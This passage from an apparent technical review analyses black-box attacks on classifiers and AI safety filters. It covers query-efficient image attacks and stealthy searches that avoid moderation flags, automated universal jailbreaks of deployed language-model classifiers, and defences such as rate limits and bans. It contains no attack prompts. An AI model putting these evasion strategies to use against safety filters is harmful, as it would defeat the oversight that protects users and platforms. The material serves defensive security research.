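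Some of the best laboratory results are images that could not be saved exactly as ordinary files, which store brightness in whole levels. HopSkipJump's median distance of 0.84 after 20,000 queries corresponds to an average change of about half a level. Rounding would erase many of those changes and double others, and the classifier might then label the image correctly again.

Brendel and colleagues had already found commercial systems harder in 2017, when they tried the Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models that recognise brands and celebrities. They used only the name the service returned, not its score. For a few pictures the changes were as small as in the laboratory, but most were between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ in squared size, or roughly 8 to 25 brightness levels, and some left slightly visible noise. Rounding may not be the only reason for the larger changes, since Clarifai's models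 also differed from the laboratory ones. The paper shows ten hand-picked examples, which is too few to give a success rate. Small samples are common in tests on commercial services because researchers pay for every query.

### Why text is harder still

Rounding makes the steps in an image coarser, but text has no small steps. An attacker could try to build a path from an allowed request to a blocked one by replacing one word at a time. With 12 words to replace, there are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible mixtures of the two requests, and most of them would be ungrammatical or mean something unrelated. A binary search along such a path would find a point where the label changes, but the text there might be useless to the attacker.

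The slope estimates fail on text because they add up fractions of many random changes, and a sentence can't contain 30% of one replacement word and 50% of another. Image changes also have opposites. If brightening part of a picture moves it towards the correct label, darkening it will probably move it away. Word replacements have no such opposites, so when one fails, the attacker doesn't learn which other one would work.

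Keeping changes that succeed and discarding the rest requires no slope and can apply to any kind of input. But the Boundary Attack and RayS also require measuring how far each candidate is from the original. A short formula gives that distance for images without a query. For text, a person or another model has to judge whether the new version is still the same request, and that judgment may be slow or wrong.

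Whether an attack has succeeded also depends on meaning. If no colour value in a photograph of a dog changes by more than 8/255, it still looks like the same dog, so a new label is almost certainly the classifier's mistake. When a text filter allows a changed request, it may be right to do so. Replacing the name of a nerve agent with that of a common fertiliser, for example, could get a blocked question allowed because the new question is harmless. The attacker has then found where the filter is supposed to switch rather than a weakness. Query counts for image attacks don't include the work of distinguishing correct switches from weaknesses.

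## The cost of queries that get flagged

The query counts in the previous section give every query the same weight. That suits a researcher who pays a fixed fee per image, but not someone trying to get banned pictures past a social network's filter. That person loses almost nothing when an upload passes, but a flagged upload can lead to a temporary restriction or the loss of the account.

Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count flagged queries separately. In their model, an attack costs

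$$
\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}},
$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of all queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ is the number that the filter flags, $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flag.

The choice between two attacks depends only on the ratio $r=c_{\text{flagged}}/c_0$. Suppose one attack needs 1,000 queries and draws 500 flags, while another needs 3,000 queries and draws 100. In units of $c_0$, they cost $1{,}000+500r$ and $3{,}000+100r$, so the second attack costs less when a flag costs more than five queries.

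A query counts as flagged only when the filter blocks it, so a puppy photo blocked by mistake counts and a harmful picture that gets through does not.

### How many flags the existing attacks draw

Debenedetti and colleagues counted the flagged queries in the attacks on ResNet-50 compared in the previous section. ImageNet is not a collection of harmful images, so they treated each photograph's correct class as the one the filter flags.

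| Limit on the change | Attack | Median flagged queries | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance of 10 | OPT | 4,975 | 51% |
| Straight-line distance of 10 | Boundary Attack | 3,843 | 84% |
| Straight-line distance of 10 | Sign-OPT | 1,528 | 53% |
| Straight-line distance of 10 | HopSkipJump | 953 | 54% |
| 8/255 per colour value | HopSkipJump | 1,789 | 50% |
| 8/255 per colour value | RayS | 244 | 74% |

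Flagged shares near 50% are expected from attacks that make random changes close to a nearly flat boundary. RayS has a larger share of its queries flagged because most of the new directions it tests are no better than the best one so far.

Score-based attacks usually start from the original, blocked picture, so nearly every query draws a flag until the attack succeeds. They can still draw fewer flags in total. Square Attack averaged 73 queries against a ResNet-50, and so at most 73 flags, though under a looser limit than RayS had.

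### The egg-dropping puzzle

To reduce the number of flags, Debenedetti and colleagues borrowed from a puzzle about finding the highest floor of an $N$-floor building from which an egg can fall without breaking. A person with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until the egg breaks. A person with plenty of eggs can use binary search, which takes far fewer drops but breaks more eggs.

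An attacker who measures the distance to a decision boundary has the same problem. The ground floor is a picture that passes, the top floor is the original picture, and an egg breaks when the filter raises a flag. If the attacker wants a precision of one part in 10,000, the building has 10,000 floors. Three ways of searching it are:

- Binary search takes about 14 queries, of which about 7 draw flags.
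- A two-stage search moves from the allowed picture towards the original in steps of 100 floors. After the first flag, it goes back to the last step that passed and continues one floor at a time. It takes up to 200 queries and draws 2 flags.
- A one-way search goes one floor at a time from the start. It takes up to 10,000 queries and draws 1 flag.

In units of $c_0$, these searches cost $14+7r$, $200+2r$ and $10{,}000+r$. The two-stage search becomes cheaper than binary search when

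$$
14+7r>200+2r,\quad\text{or}\quad r>\frac{186}{5}\approx 37,
$$

and the one-way search becomes the cheapest when $200+2r>10{,}000+r$, or $r>9{,}800$. Both results assume that the longer searches use their maximum number of queries. If the boundary is equally likely to be on any floor, those searches take about half as many on average, and the ratios fall to about 17 and 4,900.

An attacker can also add stages. A three-stage search takes up to 66 queries and draws 3 flags, so it would have the lowest total cost of the four searches when a flag costs between about 13 and 134 times as much as a query. In general, a search that can draw at most $k$ flags needs a number of queries that grows as $N^{1/k}$.

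### Which attacks can avoid flags

A one-way search over 10,000 possible boundary positions gives the attacker about 13 bits of information for a single flag. Binary search gives about 2 bits per flag. Checking whether a random change crosses a flat boundary also gives about 2 bits per flag, because each check gives 1 bit and half of the checks draw flags.

The attacks in the previous section use different proportions of distance measurements and single checks. Replacing binary search with a one-way search helps only with the distance measurements. OPT is therefore easy to adapt, since distance measurements make up 98% of its queries, while the Boundary Attack uses none and is hard to make less conspicuous.

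Debenedetti and colleagues also compared OPT's slope estimate, which uses distances, with the sign method of Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump. Suppose a picture has $d$ colour values and the attack takes $T$ steps. Up to constant factors, OPT measures $T/d$ distances per step in their proof, and each measurement triggers one flag, for a total of $T^2/d$ flags. The sign method makes $Td$ checks per step, half of which are flagged, for a total of about $T^2d$. The distance method therefore triggers fewer flags by a factor of $d^2$, about $2\times10^{10}$ for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

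The proof assumes that the distance to the boundary has a bounded slope as the direction changes and, for the OPT estimate, that this slope doesn't change abruptly. More importantly, both totals are upper bounds taken from earlier proofs, so the true gap may be much smaller. In the previous section's flat-boundary calculation, the distance method has no advantage. The sign method needs about 1.6 times as many directions, but only half of its checks are flagged, so it draws about 0.8 flags for each one drawn by the distance method.

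### What the modified attacks achieved

In experiments, the number of flagged queries fell by far less than a factor of $d^2$. Debenedetti and colleagues built "stealthy" versions of four attacks and tested them on 500 pictures from each of three sets: ordinary ImageNet photographs, photographs of dogs, and pictures that an open classifier rated as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work. The best versions reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3 compared with the originals. The table shows the results for the ordinary ImageNet photographs.

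| Attack | Search | Flagged queries divided by | Unflagged queries multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | One-way | 7.25 | 352 |
| OPT | Two-stage | 4.09 | 4.62 |
| Sign-OPT, with fewer checks per estimate | One-way | 1.81 | 387 |
| Sign-OPT, with fewer checks per estimate | Two-stage | 1.77 | 4.79 |
| HopSkipJump, with distances instead of signs | One-way | 1.56 | 1,419 |
| HopSkipJump, with distances instead of signs | Two-stage | 0.78 (more flags than before) | 30 |
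| RayS, with early stopping | One-way | 2.37 | 3.42 |
| RayS, with early stopping | Two-stage | 1.77 | 0.92 |

Counting only flagged queries changes the ranking of the attacks. Modified OPT needed 686 flagged queries to bring the median picture within a distance of 10, while the original HopSkipJump needed 953, even though OPT is older and needs more queries in total.

The modified HopSkipJump drew the fewest flags under the straight-line limit, but it made many more unflagged queries. The increase is 350–1,400 times according to the paper's introduction. In the detailed ImageNet results, the upper figure is for HopSkipJump and the lower one is for OPT. By the median counts, the modified HopSkipJump avoids about 340 flags by sending about 1.1 million more allowed queries. That saves money only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 allowed queries.

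Adapting RayS involved much less overhead. When the modified attack finds a better direction, it stops measuring the distance along it once it knows that the distance is at least 10% shorter than before, so many measurements end without a flag. With a two-stage search, the modified attack used fewer flagged and fewer unflagged queries than the original, so it would be the better choice even if flagged queries were no worse than unflagged ones.

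### A test on a commercial image filter

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial service that detects nudity and adult content. The service rates each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. On 200 pictures, the stealthy version of RayS reached a median distance of 32/255 with 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original version. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures still showed the same content.

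The stealthy attack used 311 queries in total, 38% more than the original's 225, although another passage of the paper puts the increase at 21%. With the 38% figure, the stealthy attack is already the better choice if avoiding a flag is worth about one ordinary query.

The service charged the same for every query and expected customers to submit adult content, so nobody risked a ban. The test measured how many flags the attacks drew, but not whether either attack could have finished on a platform that penalizes flagged queries. To estimate this, the researchers applied rules Meta published in 2023, under which seven violations led to a one-day posting restriction. At seven flags per account, the stealthy attack would use up 12 accounts for a typical picture, and the original attack would use up 25. Disguising 100 pictures with the stealthy attack would draw about 7,900 flags.

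### How much a flag costs

Companies rarely say how they punish repeated flags, so the ratio $r$ is hard to estimate. In 2023, Meta's rules set a 30-day restriction after ten violations, with further penalties up to the loss of the account. Facebook users could upload 1,000 photos to one album. X, formerly Twitter, allowed up to 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which Debenedetti and colleagues guessed to mean 5 to 10. They concluded that an account could send at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones. This estimate assumes that the attacker's main expense is opening new accounts and that an attack should take no more than a few days.

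The modified HopSkipJump needs a ratio of about 3,300 to save money, so it would do so at the upper end of that range but not at the lower end. The modified RayS would save money throughout the range.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object in *Rewriting the Budget* that the stealthy attacks ignore the cost of unflagged queries. They imagine an attacker on X who has to open a new account after either 10 violations or 2,400 posts. A flag then uses up only as much of an account as about 240 ordinary posts. With the median counts from Debenedetti and colleagues, the original HopSkipJump would use up about 95 accounts because of its flags, and the stealthy version about 470 because of its unflagged posts.

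The number of accounts an attacker needs depends on how long they can wait. The limit on posts resets every day, so an attacker who spread the stealthy attack over five days could reuse the same accounts and would need about 95, no more than for the original attack. With more time, the stealthy attack would need fewer.

### Attacks for any cost ratio

Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that take the cost ratio as an input. They set the cost of an unflagged query to 1 and write $c^\star$ for the total cost of a flagged one, so $c^\star=1+r$. They changed two parts of the existing attacks.

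Their search divides the remaining interval in the ratio $1:c^\star$ instead of in half. This is binary search when $c^\star=1$ and becomes a one-way search when $c^\star$ is very large. With $c^\star=1{,}000$ and 10,000 floors, the attacker would first test the tenth floor, then move up in slowly shrinking steps. Across 100 ImageNet photographs at that ratio, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the new search.

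This way of dividing the interval adapts automatically to each ratio. The paper says that it also minimises the expected cost, but the two-stage search has a lower expected cost in a calculation for 10,000 equally likely floors at $c^\star=1{,}000$. The average cost is about 6,700 for binary search, 2,600 for the new search and 2,100 for the two-stage search. The ratio between the first two agrees well with the measured ratio.

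The other improvement is to the slope estimate that HopSkipJump makes from single checks. Debenedetti and colleagues had thought it hard to reduce the flags in this step, because that requires knowing something about the boundary's shape. Salmani and colleagues assume that the boundary is flat near the current picture. They move the centre of the random changes slightly into the allowed region, so that fewer changes cross the boundary. They correct for the imbalance by giving each flagged change more weight. If 90% of the changes pass, a flagged change counts nine times as much as an allowed one.

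The attacker learns more per flag when flags are rarer. Each flag yields 2 bits when half of the checks are flagged, about 4.7 bits when 10% are, and about 8 bits when 1% are. But each check then yields less information, so the attacker needs more checks. The best distance to move therefore depends on how serious the consequences of a flag are for the attacker.

Salmani and colleagues tested the changes on 500 ImageNet photographs. On a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier than ResNet-50, they set $c^\star$ to 1,000 and allowed a total cost of 250,000, enough for at most 250 flags. HopSkipJump's median distance fell from 22.46 to 10.74. For GeoDA, a related attack that treats the boundary as locally flat, it fell from 9.83 to 4.35. Both reductions are larger than the "up to 40%" in the paper's summary. With $c^\star$ at 2 or 5, the gains were small, because binary search and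 the ordinary slope estimate already work well when each flag adds little to the total cost.

The new attacks also did better than the stealthy HopSkipJump on ResNet-50 when a flag counted as much as 10,000 or 100,000 ordinary queries, and even when the researchers counted only flags. Attackers can therefore sometimes draw fewer flags without sending over a thousand times more unflagged queries. But the researchers ran the classifiers themselves, so nobody risked losing an account, and the method adds a setting that they tuned on 20 pictures.

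### When a few hundred flags are too many

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) doubt that such reductions would matter in practice. They call the stealthy attacks a promising first step but argue that even a few hundred bad queries are plenty to alert a defender. They compare probing a classifier to guessing a password and point out that a login page locks the account after a few failures, while research on evasion usually lets the attacker keep trying.

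Eykholt and colleagues argue this point but did not measure it. Their experiments on detecting attacks used other attacks and detectors that look for similar queries, so the results do not show how many flags a real platform tolerates. Meta's published rules support their objection if the attacker has only one account, since 79 flags are more than ten times the number that led to a restriction. If the attacker spreads the flags over 12 accounts, each account draws only six or seven, and the objection holds only if the platform can tell that the accounts belong together. A later section covers how platforms enforce bans and link accounts.

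### What the penalty does to the attacker's choice

The formula assigns the same cost to every flag, but real penalties increase in steps. Under Meta's rules, restrictions on posting began with the seventh flag. For an attacker with many accounts, the average cost of a flag is roughly the price of an account divided by the number of flags it can receive before it becomes useless. If a \$7 account can receive seven flags, each flag costs \$1. The platform can raise that cost by making accounts harder to obtain or by tolerating fewer flags.

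The table shows what an attacker would pay to measure one distance in the search with 10,000 floors if each query costs a tenth of a cent. The longer searches are priced at their maximum length.

| Cost of a flag | Binary search | Two-stage search | One-way search |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$0.01 | \$0.08 | \$0.22 | \$10.01 |
| \$1 | \$7.01 | \$2.20 | \$11.00 |
| \$20 | \$140.01 | \$40.20 | \$30.00 |

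The price per query is the same in every row, but the cheapest search changes with the penalty per flag, so a rational attacker would use a different search in each row. A flag in the last row costs 2,000 times as much as in the first, but the cheapest search costs only about 360 times as much, because the attacker has switched to a method that draws fewer flags.

Raising the price per query instead would push the attacker back towards binary search, which uses few queries but triggers more flags. It would also charge every honest user for every picture. A penalty affects only people whose pictures the filter flags, though some of them will be innocent. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, someone who uploads 1,000 holiday photographs will get about 10 flags, enough for a 30-day restriction under Meta's 2023 rules. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same person would get about one.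 A platform with a more accurate filter can therefore set a harsher penalty without doing more harm to innocent users.

Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that developers judge a defence by the number of flagged queries an attack needs before it succeeds. They also recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that anyone can calculate the cost of an attack on a particular platform. Both numbers matter to a defender because a heavy penalty for flagged queries gives attackers a reason to send thousands of allowed pictures for every one that is flagged. A platform that examines only flagged uploads would miss most of the queries in such an attack.

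## What tests on deployed language-model filters have found

Much of the early evidence on how well deployed language-model filters resist attack comes from people whom developers rewarded for breaking them. In a 2025 contest that offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak, participants spent about 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in more than 300,000 chats. Over seven days, four participants extracted harmful answers to the eight target questions, but only one universal jailbreak was found, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026).

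Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that individual attacks on an unguarded model succeeded 86% of the time, and that the first classifiers cut this to 4.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 attacks at the lower rate would have a nearly 90% chance of at least one success, though a single success matters less than a universal jailbreak.

### Human testers and four designs

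Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise on four successive designs. They count a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The last column of the table shows the number of attacks that reached this level of detail on all eight questions.

| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks |
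|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final version, with a probe of the model's internal state | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The final version has the lowest rate after about 1,736 hours of testing, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the first design's rate, testers would find 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They would find 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average in the same number of queries, and none about a third of the time. These calculations assume that testers were equally skilled and motivated in every round, although Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and rewards during the testing. The final version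 may well be stronger, but a test of this size can't establish by how much.

A contest also tests a filter only against the people who enter. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside it did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### An automated search with one bit per query

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a method that removes most of the human effort from attacking the filter itself. The paper later appeared in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The method searches by trial and error for text that keeps the filter from flagging the harmful question sent with it, and its only feedback is whether the filter flagged each attempt.

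The search produced universal jailbreaks against both of its commercial targets. The scores below come from questions the search had not used and reflect how many specific technical details the answers contained.

| | Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
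| Price of those queries | \$330 | \$210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score within 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with further prompting | 68% | Not reported |
| Best score with further prompting | 80.4% | Not reported |

The averages cover only queries that returned an answer, so they measure how detailed the answers were, not how often attempts succeeded. If half the attempts had returned nothing, an average of 68% would fall to 34% across all attempts. Davies and colleagues report lower averages when they include blocked queries and the model's own refusals.

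The two columns are also a poor basis for comparing the companies. Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system, while AISI wrote those for GPT-5, basing them on OpenAI's policies. The higher score for GPT-5 could reflect easier questions, a model more likely to answer, or a weaker filter.

Anthropic said it knew of no fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against its classifiers before the one in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, and that this attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said more narrowly that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's input classifier without starting from attacks written by people. The abstract of the paper's ICML version repeats only the claim about Anthropic.

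### How far the query counts carry over

The searches against the two text filters used fewer queries than the 1.2 million per picture that the Boundary Attack averaged when run to its limit. Random guessing would not have been enough, since it never succeeded when Davies and colleagues tried it on a much simpler filter, made by prompting the small model GPT-4.1-nano. Their own search beat that simpler filter in 25,000–30,000 queries. The commercial filters took more than 20 times as many, although the target questions differed.

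An attacker has to run a new search for each picture, but can reuse a universal jailbreak for many questions until the developer changes the filter. Spread over 100 questions, the queries used to find a jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers cost \$3.30 per question.

The money spent on queries was a small part of what the attack required. Developing the method took months, and UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. Davies and colleagues withheld some details of the method, and experienced engineers who tried to build it from the public paper had to do substantial extra work. Davies and colleagues also point out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist attackers with less skill and smaller query budgets. Developing such an attack does take more skill and more queries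 than those attackers have, but using a finished attack text takes far less skill than creating one.

The researchers also used accounts that were exempt from bans. They report a large number of flags and expect that ordinary accounts would have lost access. If the filter had flagged only one query in ten, the search against Anthropic's classifiers would have produced 66,000 flags. Under the cost formula from the previous section, a penalty worth \$1 per flag would add \$66,000 to a \$330 attack. AISI therefore recommends watching for patterns across many queries. The test shows that an attacker could find a universal jailbreak through one-bit responses, but it doesn't show that a paying customer could have finished the search.

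The automated search defeated only the filter. The researchers used a separate jailbreak, written by people, to overcome the refusals that the developer had trained into the main model. AISI considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the classifiers, so needing one may matter little to an expert, but no one has shown the whole attack running without human help. The method also treats the filter as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same decision. Davies and colleagues did not test filters with a large random element, which might produce false signals about whether a change had helped.

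### Anthropic's own repeat of the attack

AISI attacked the classifiers that guarded Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025. Anthropic began its trial of the final design in the first table four days later, so the AISI result probably concerns an older version. In May 2026, however, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, all at Anthropic, reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that they had run the same kind of search against the company's deployed classifiers.

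The researchers generated 135 attack texts in one search, combined them with 25 harmful biology prompts, and had the latest deployed classifier score the exchanges. The classifier let 92–100% of the exchanges through, depending on which of three Claude models had answered. The paper's main text gives no query count, so it is unclear whether the newer classifier made the search longer.

Zhu and colleagues' evasion rate counts every exchange that the classifier does not block, which could include exchanges in which the model politely declined. The test also used only 25 prompts, so 92% means 23 of them. Even if all 25 had passed, the result would be compatible with a filter that blocks about 11% of such prompts in the long run.

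The researchers also measured how much an attack reduces the quality of the answers, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. This loss can be large for attacks that make the model read or write in disguised language. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. AISI's attack reduced the three guarded models' accuracy on harmless biology questions by less than 5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 2% when it reasoned at full length.

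Differences in method may explain why this result differs from AISI's average of 25.5% before further prompting. Zhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and took the best result from ten ways of asking, while AISI scored long answers for technical detail. A model can choose the right option and still give a vague explanation. Harmless questions are also an imperfect stand-in for harmful ones.

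Zhu and colleagues tried 28 other attacks, mostly from experienced testers, and the majority almost never got past the classifier. One attack evaded it 84% of the time on two of the models but reduced their accuracy by 10–14%. The classifiers therefore stop most of what people have tried, consistent with the human contests, but remain vulnerable to a search that adapts to their responses.

### An open pipeline whose stages were visible

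McKenzie and colleagues attacked their own pipeline, in which filters based on Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 guarded another open-weight model, Qwen3-14B. Their attack, STACK, finds a way past each component in turn and combines the results. It succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful questions when the researchers could see which stage had blocked a request. Rewording the questions without attacking the filters never succeeded.

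The attack counted as successful on a question if any of 40 reworded versions drew a fully harmful answer. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the 71% success rate would correspond to about 3% per attempt. That rate was also the highest among four finished attacks. Developing all the versions took 507 hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

The other version of STACK succeeded on 33% of the questions, or about 1% per attempt on the same assumption. The researchers prepared it on a substitute pipeline in 15 processor-hours and present it as evidence that an attack can work without access to the target. But to save time, they chose the best attack texts by testing them on the target's individual filters. An attacker without that access would have to test combinations on the whole pipeline, which takes more queries. The 33% is therefore better evidence that a weakness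 can carry over from one filter to another than that an attacker can prepare everything in private.

The transferred attack works only if the filter reads the whole answer first, so it would also fail against filters like Anthropic's, which check an answer while the model is writing it. However, the experimental filters' 15% refusal rate should have made them harder to evade. McKenzie and colleagues also report finding weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking one component at a time. This supports the general approach, but the 71% and 33% figures apply only to their own pipeline.

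### The claim that a filter can be copied

Yao, Xia and colleagues claim in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (November 2025) to have extracted the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than \$85 in query charges. They trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to imitate each system and report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92.

The training method makes the claim doubtful. Yao and colleagues asked each commercial system to score texts written by the copy, and used the scores as feedback. Those scores come from the chatbot. A separate filter may have a different policy and threshold, and its decisions are normally visible only when it blocks something. The copy may therefore have learned what the chatbot rates as acceptable without learning what the filter blocks. In another version of the experiment, the copy learned from the systems' safe answers,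 which also reflect the combined effects of the model's training and any filter.

The figure of 0.92 comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics, so it doesn't measure agreement on blocked and allowed requests either. Two chatbots trained to be helpful and polite could give the same answers to most of those questions even if one hadn't been trained on the other's outputs. A fair test would compare the trained copy with the same Llama model before training.

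A more direct comparison in the paper suggests the opposite. The researchers gave the systems and their copies a set of jailbreak attempts and had another model, LlamaGuard, score the responses for harmful content, with lower scores being safer.

| System imitated | Score of the system | Score of its best copy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 |

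ChatGPT's copy scored eight times as high as ChatGPT, so an attack that worked on the copy might well fail on the original. The copies came closer on a second set of attacks, where ChatGPT scored 0.164 and its copy 0.219. With GPT-4o as the judge, the copy scored lower than the original on that set. But similar averages don't show that a copy and its original block the same requests, because two filters could each let through a different 10% of attacks.

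Yao and colleagues also measured how well their copies separated harmful inputs from harmless ones, and reported 84–90% accuracy. That makes the copies usable as filters, but they could correctly classify an input that the original misclassifies, and those are the inputs an attacker would most like to know about. The printed formula for another measure, "learning progress", has its fraction upside down, so a copy that had moved halfway from its starting point to the target would score 2 instead of 0.5. This may be only a misprint, but it makes the reported progress hard to interpret.

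### Tests and replies later in 2026

AISI's testers have since found universal jailbreaks in newer systems. In April 2026, they developed one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

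*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a similar result for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic included in the model's documentation. AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. CNAS links the GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 results to AISI's automated search but offers no evidence that the testers used it. Six hours of expert work is hard to compare with the 1,736 hours in which Anthropic's testers found no universal jailbreak, because the tests covered different subjects and filters, and AISI's team had spent two years attacking such systems.

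A separate dispute about Fable 5 shows how little a report of a jailbreak establishes without supporting details. In June, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic described a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak and said it had received only "verbal evidence", while the government relied on a partner it called highly credible. The government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. CNAS recommends that officials reproduce such attacks and judge how many requests they work on, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could repeat them.

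Both developers had at least six weeks' notice of AISI's automated search before publication. They reproduced it and built defences against it, and Anthropic shared early findings on how to make individual filters more resistant. OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks before the preview of GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, and planned to keep searching while the model was in use. A developer can run such a search without having accounts banned, and can retrain the filter on the results.

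### Evasion, identification and copying

The evidence is strongest for evasion. Davies et al. and Zhu et al. evaded companies' deployed filters, and McKenzie et al. evaded realistic filters of their own. None needed a copy of the target filter. But finding one text that gets past a filter after 660,000 queries leaves most of the decision boundary unknown, as do the theoretical attacks on convex filters.

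AISI's search relied on distinguishing a flag from an ordinary answer, and the more successful version of STACK relied on knowing which stage had blocked a request. The researchers got this information from the systems' responses but did not measure how often an outsider would get it wrong. Hackett and Garraghan did measure this and found the high accuracy reported earlier, so their study remains the most direct evidence that outsiders can identify which component refused.

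The evidence is weakest for extraction, in which an attacker trains a copy of the filter. Yao and colleagues show that a small model can learn some of a chatbot's stated judgement with few resources, but they don't show that it reproduces a separate filter. Showing that would require comparing the model with the filter on blocked and allowed requests, especially those near the boundary, and testing whether attacks developed on the copy also work on the original.

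## Rate limits, account bans and monitoring across queries

UK AISI's researchers ran their automated searches on accounts that were exempt from bans, so their totals of 660,000 and 800,000 queries show how many a search takes when nobody tries to stop it. With ordinary customers, a developer can cap the number of queries an account may send in a given time, penalise an account for flagged queries, or look for patterns across many queries that suggest a search. Caps slow an attacker down, and penalties can make them lose accounts. Recognising a pattern could stop a search near its start, but only if the developer can tell which queries are part of the same search.

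### Caps on the number of queries

If a search needs $Q$ queries and each of $A$ accounts may send $r$ queries per unit of time, the search lasts at least

$$
\text{time}=\frac{Q}{r\,A}.
$$

The table applies this formula to the 660,000 queries made in the search against Anthropic's classifiers. The first limit is the one Google set for its image-recognition service in 2019, and the others are illustrative.

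| Limit per account | Accounts | Time for 660,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 a minute | 1 | 6 hours |
| 50 a minute | 1 | 9 days |
| 1,000 a day | 1 | 660 days |
| 1,000 a day | 100 | 6.6 days |

A cap on queries per account delays a search but doesn't stop it, and an attacker with 100 accounts finishes 100 times faster. Caps are even less effective against attacks on image classifiers, because those attacks need fewer queries. With a cap of 1,000 queries a day, one account could send HopSkipJump's median of 1,752 queries in two days.

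The delay helps most if the filter changes before the search ends. Anthropic rewrote and retrained the biology filter of Claude Fable 5 about two months after release, so an attacker whose search takes 660 days could face several versions. Some of the attacker's progress might carry over between versions, but no one has measured how much.

Caps and better filters reinforce each other. Davies and colleagues summarise an early Anthropic analysis, which found that classifiers that read the model's internal state may resist this kind of search better than classifiers that read text. If switching to internal-state classifiers made the search take five times as many queries, every duration in the table would be five times as long.

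A low cap also hurts large customers. A company whose chatbot serves 50,000 people, each sending two requests a day, needs 100,000 a day, 100 times the limit in the last two rows. The developer can give established customers a higher limit, but that makes their accounts more valuable to an attacker who can take one over.

### Bans and the number of accounts

If a search draws $F$ flags and the developer closes an account at its $k$th flag, the attacker needs about

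$$
\text{accounts}=\frac{F}{k}.
$$

Davies and colleagues report many flags but don't give the share of queries flagged. Suppose the filter flags half of the 660,000 queries, which is plausible for a search that stays close to the decision boundary. With a limit of 20 flags per account, the attacker needs $330{,}000/20=16{,}500$ accounts. If the filter flagged only a tenth, 3,300 accounts would be enough.

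Losing an account doesn't undo the attacker's progress. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), a study of attacks on image classifiers, assumes that a banned attacker will switch to another account or network address and continue from the same point. Bans therefore stop a search only if the attacker runs out of accounts or money.

The price of an account then matters more than the price of a query. The queries cost \$330 in total, while 16,500 accounts cost \$16,500 at \$1 each or \$330,000 at \$20 each.

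A slow ban also gives an attacker more queries per account. OpenAI usually allows about seven days of continued high-risk requests before it ends an organisation's access to GPT-5. The delay gives honest customers time to find the cause of the requests. But at 50 queries a minute, an account could send 504,000 queries in that time. A developer that wants to warn customers before banning them may need to lower their rate limits during the warning period.

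### Honest users who collect flags

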